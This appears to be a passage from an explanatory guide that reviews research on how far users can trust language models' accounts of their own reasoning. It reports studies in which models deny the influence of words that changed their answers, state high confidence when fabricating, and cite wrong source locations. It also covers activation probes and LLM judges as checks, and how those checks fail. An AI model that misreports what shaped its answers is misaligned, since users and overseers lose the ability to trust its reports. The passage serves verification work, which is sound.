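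In one example, a model was about to write "complete", which had a probability of 14.4%. When the researchers removed an earlier "and", that probability fell to 8.5%, and "significant" became the most likely next word at 12.1%. When asked about the effect of removing the "and", the model predicted no change. Jiang and colleagues call this phantom context influence.

Across three sets of questions, the two Qwen models denied the influence of 31.3% to 79.7% of the words that had changed their next word, and the two Gemma models denied 10.7% to 46.4%. In a second test, the models denied the influence of 9.1% to 68.0% of the words in the prompt that had substantially changed the probability of the whole response.

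The models' answers were not random, though. People who reviewed 150 of the words that one model had dismissed agreed that 87% were unnecessary to the reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential word that the model had called irrelevant, the smallest model's score on school mathematics rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. When they suppressed the most influential word whether or not the model had called it irrelevant, the score fell to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed to solve the problem.

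The models were fairly good at judging which words should matter, but much worse at reporting which words had mattered. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 and human annotators largely agreed with the models' judgments, which suggests that the models were judging the visible text much as an outside reader would. If the policy researcher asks a model whether it used the report, its answer will probably reflect whether the report should matter. A report on audits obviously should matter to a comparison about audits, so the model could easily answer yes even if it relied on memory.

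The study tested only four open-weight models on reasoning problems, and only the influence of single words, many of them words like "and". The instructions for the test on whole responses described such words as almost always filler, which encouraged the models to deny that the words had influenced them. The published rates cover only words that had an effect, so they don't show how often a model claims to have used something it ignored, which is the error that would mislead the researcher.

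A model's answer to "did you use the report?" is very weak evidence that the report influenced its comparison. A quotation from the report is better evidence, because the user can look it up.

### Confidence as a warning sign

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that asking a model how sure it is can be misleading. Four small models (OLMo-3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) reported higher confidence when they were fabricating than when they were right. Their stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at separating correct answers from fabricated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen fabricated one only about a third of the time.

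Confidence was highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. A request about an unread report also sounds normal. But the finding may not apply to larger models, and the paper's main text gives little detail on how the researchers collected the ratings. Yona and colleagues' results on realistic factual questions were well above chance. The direction isn't consistent, so a user can't simply reverse the ratings.

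The model's word probabilities were more informative. Mason and Anand measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates it on one. Entropy scored 0.757 on the same scale. In a test where people could check only 20% of the answers, using entropy to choose them raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 86.7%, compared with 82.8% when the longest answers were chosen.

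However, made-up citations had lower entropy than real ones. A model can easily write "Smith et al., 2024" without a source, while recalling the details of a real paper involves more uncertainty. "As the report recommends in section 4" is similarly easy to write, so low entropy would be poor evidence that the report contains such a recommendation.

Mason and Anand also prove that, in certain cases, a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't train it to be honest. They assume that an invented answer looks the same as a grounded one and that checking takes more resources than the supervisor has. Their conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. The assumptions don't hold for the policy researcher, because she has both files and can look up an audit rule in a few minutes.

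### Signs inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check it for signs that the model answered without using its input. *Mirage Probes* did this for models that handle images. A basic probe multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the response is a mirage, meaning an answer given without using the image.

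To make the test harder, the researchers trained the probes on pairs of responses to the same image. The two questions differed slightly in wording, but the model produced a suspected mirage for only one. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%. For comparison, the first column shows results from a simple classifier that saw only the words of the responses.

| Model and questions | Words only | Internal activity with the image | Change in activity when the image is removed |
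|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, college subjects | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical exams | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, college subjects | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, medical exams | 45% | 57% | 76% |

With the image present, the basic probes beat the word classifier in every row, but only by 1 to 13 points. When the researchers trained on all the labeled responses instead of matched pairs, the word classifier usually beat the basic probes. This suggests that much of what a probe can learn from ordinary responses is also visible in their wording.

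The 97% in the last column is less impressive than it looks because of how the study labeled its examples. The researchers couldn't directly observe whether a model had used an image, so they compared its response with what it said when the image was removed. They labeled the response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and a non-mirage if it said it couldn't see an image. If a model looked carefully at an X-ray and reached the same answer it would have guessed without it, its response would still be labeled a mirage.

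The most accurate probe also needs a second run without the image. Anyone who has done that run can compare the two answers directly, which is how the researchers made the labels. For now, a user who wants to know whether a report affected the answer would learn more from removing or editing the report than from using a probe.

### Checking each half of a comparison

None of these methods for finding causes shows that a comparison is correct. For that, someone has to check support, looking up each of the three claims in the sentence about audits:

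1. The draft requires an outside audit every twelve months. Look for this in the draft only.
2. The report recommends an outside audit every two years. Look for this in the report only.
3. Twelve months is shorter than two years, so the draft is stricter on frequency. Check this from the two quotations.

The comparison passes only if all three do. The first two steps keep the documents apart because a checker that is given both at once may find "every twelve months" in the draft and accept it as the report's rule. Splitting the sentence matters too, since an audit like DeepTRACE's, which checks whether a given source supports a whole statement, could mark a correct comparison as unsupported because neither document supports it alone.

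A checker that requires support for both halves of a comparison is strict. Suppose it accepts 90% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported ones, and its mistakes are independent. It would then pass 81% of comparisons in which both halves are supported (0.9 × 0.9), 9% of those with one unsupported half (0.9 × 0.1) and 1% of those with two (0.1 × 0.1). It would catch most unsupported comparisons, but it would also reject about one in five supported ones, which would then need a second look.

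Asking the model where it found each fact saves time, but the locations it gives are often wrong. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* reports that researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested this with CiteVQA, a set of 1,897 questions about PDFs. A model had to answer correctly and point to the exact paragraph, table or figure. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but only 59 when the location also had to be right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 76. The share of the evidence Gemini located fell from about 69% to 55% when a question required several documents.

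If an answer gives the wrong location, the supporting passage may still be elsewhere in the file, so the checker should search the whole document before rejecting the claim. In Zyskind's study, models withdrew most of their earlier overstatements when they reread the cited papers one at a time, so separate lookups seem worth the extra work.

### When the checker's records have gaps

A comparison can pass all three lookups and still be out of date. If a new edition of the report has replaced the attached one, the comparison correctly quotes the two-year recommendation from a document that no longer applies. Developers sometimes give an automated checker a record of which documents have replaced which, but these records are often incomplete.

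In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models acting as judges object to an outdated standard when its replacement is not stated in the record. Four models judged answers citing 48 internet standards that had each been replaced by a newer one. For each answer, the judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. They had to infer the replacement because Shah, Kakade and Patel had removed any sentence that stated it. A judge got credit only if it objected that the cited standard had been replaced.

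With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record described 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
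| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini received the same two texts each time, but one extra line made it miss 22 faults it had caught before. Although the wording "no replacement recorded" is true, every judge did worse with it than with no record. When the researchers deleted a different random half of the entries, all four judges again caught fewer faults with the record than without it. However, the two halves shared 12 standards, and the samples are small.

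Most of the missed answers passed without comment, so a user would have seen no sign of a conflict. The reply format may be part of the reason. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible objections, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other judges rarely or never did.

With the warning, every judge except Gemma caught most of the replacements it had missed because of the incomplete record, but false alarms also returned. The test included 48 older standards that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly labeled eight of these as replaced when it had only the texts, none when it had the incomplete record, and eight again when it had the record with the warning. The record was correct about all 48, so GPT-5.5 seems to have ignored it rather than weighed it against the texts.

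A developer could therefore keep the two sources separate by having the judge read only the texts, an ordinary program look up the record, and a person settle any disagreement. Shah and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and it would still depend on someone supplying the newer document. If neither the files nor the record mentions a new edition of the report, the judge has no way to tell that one exists.
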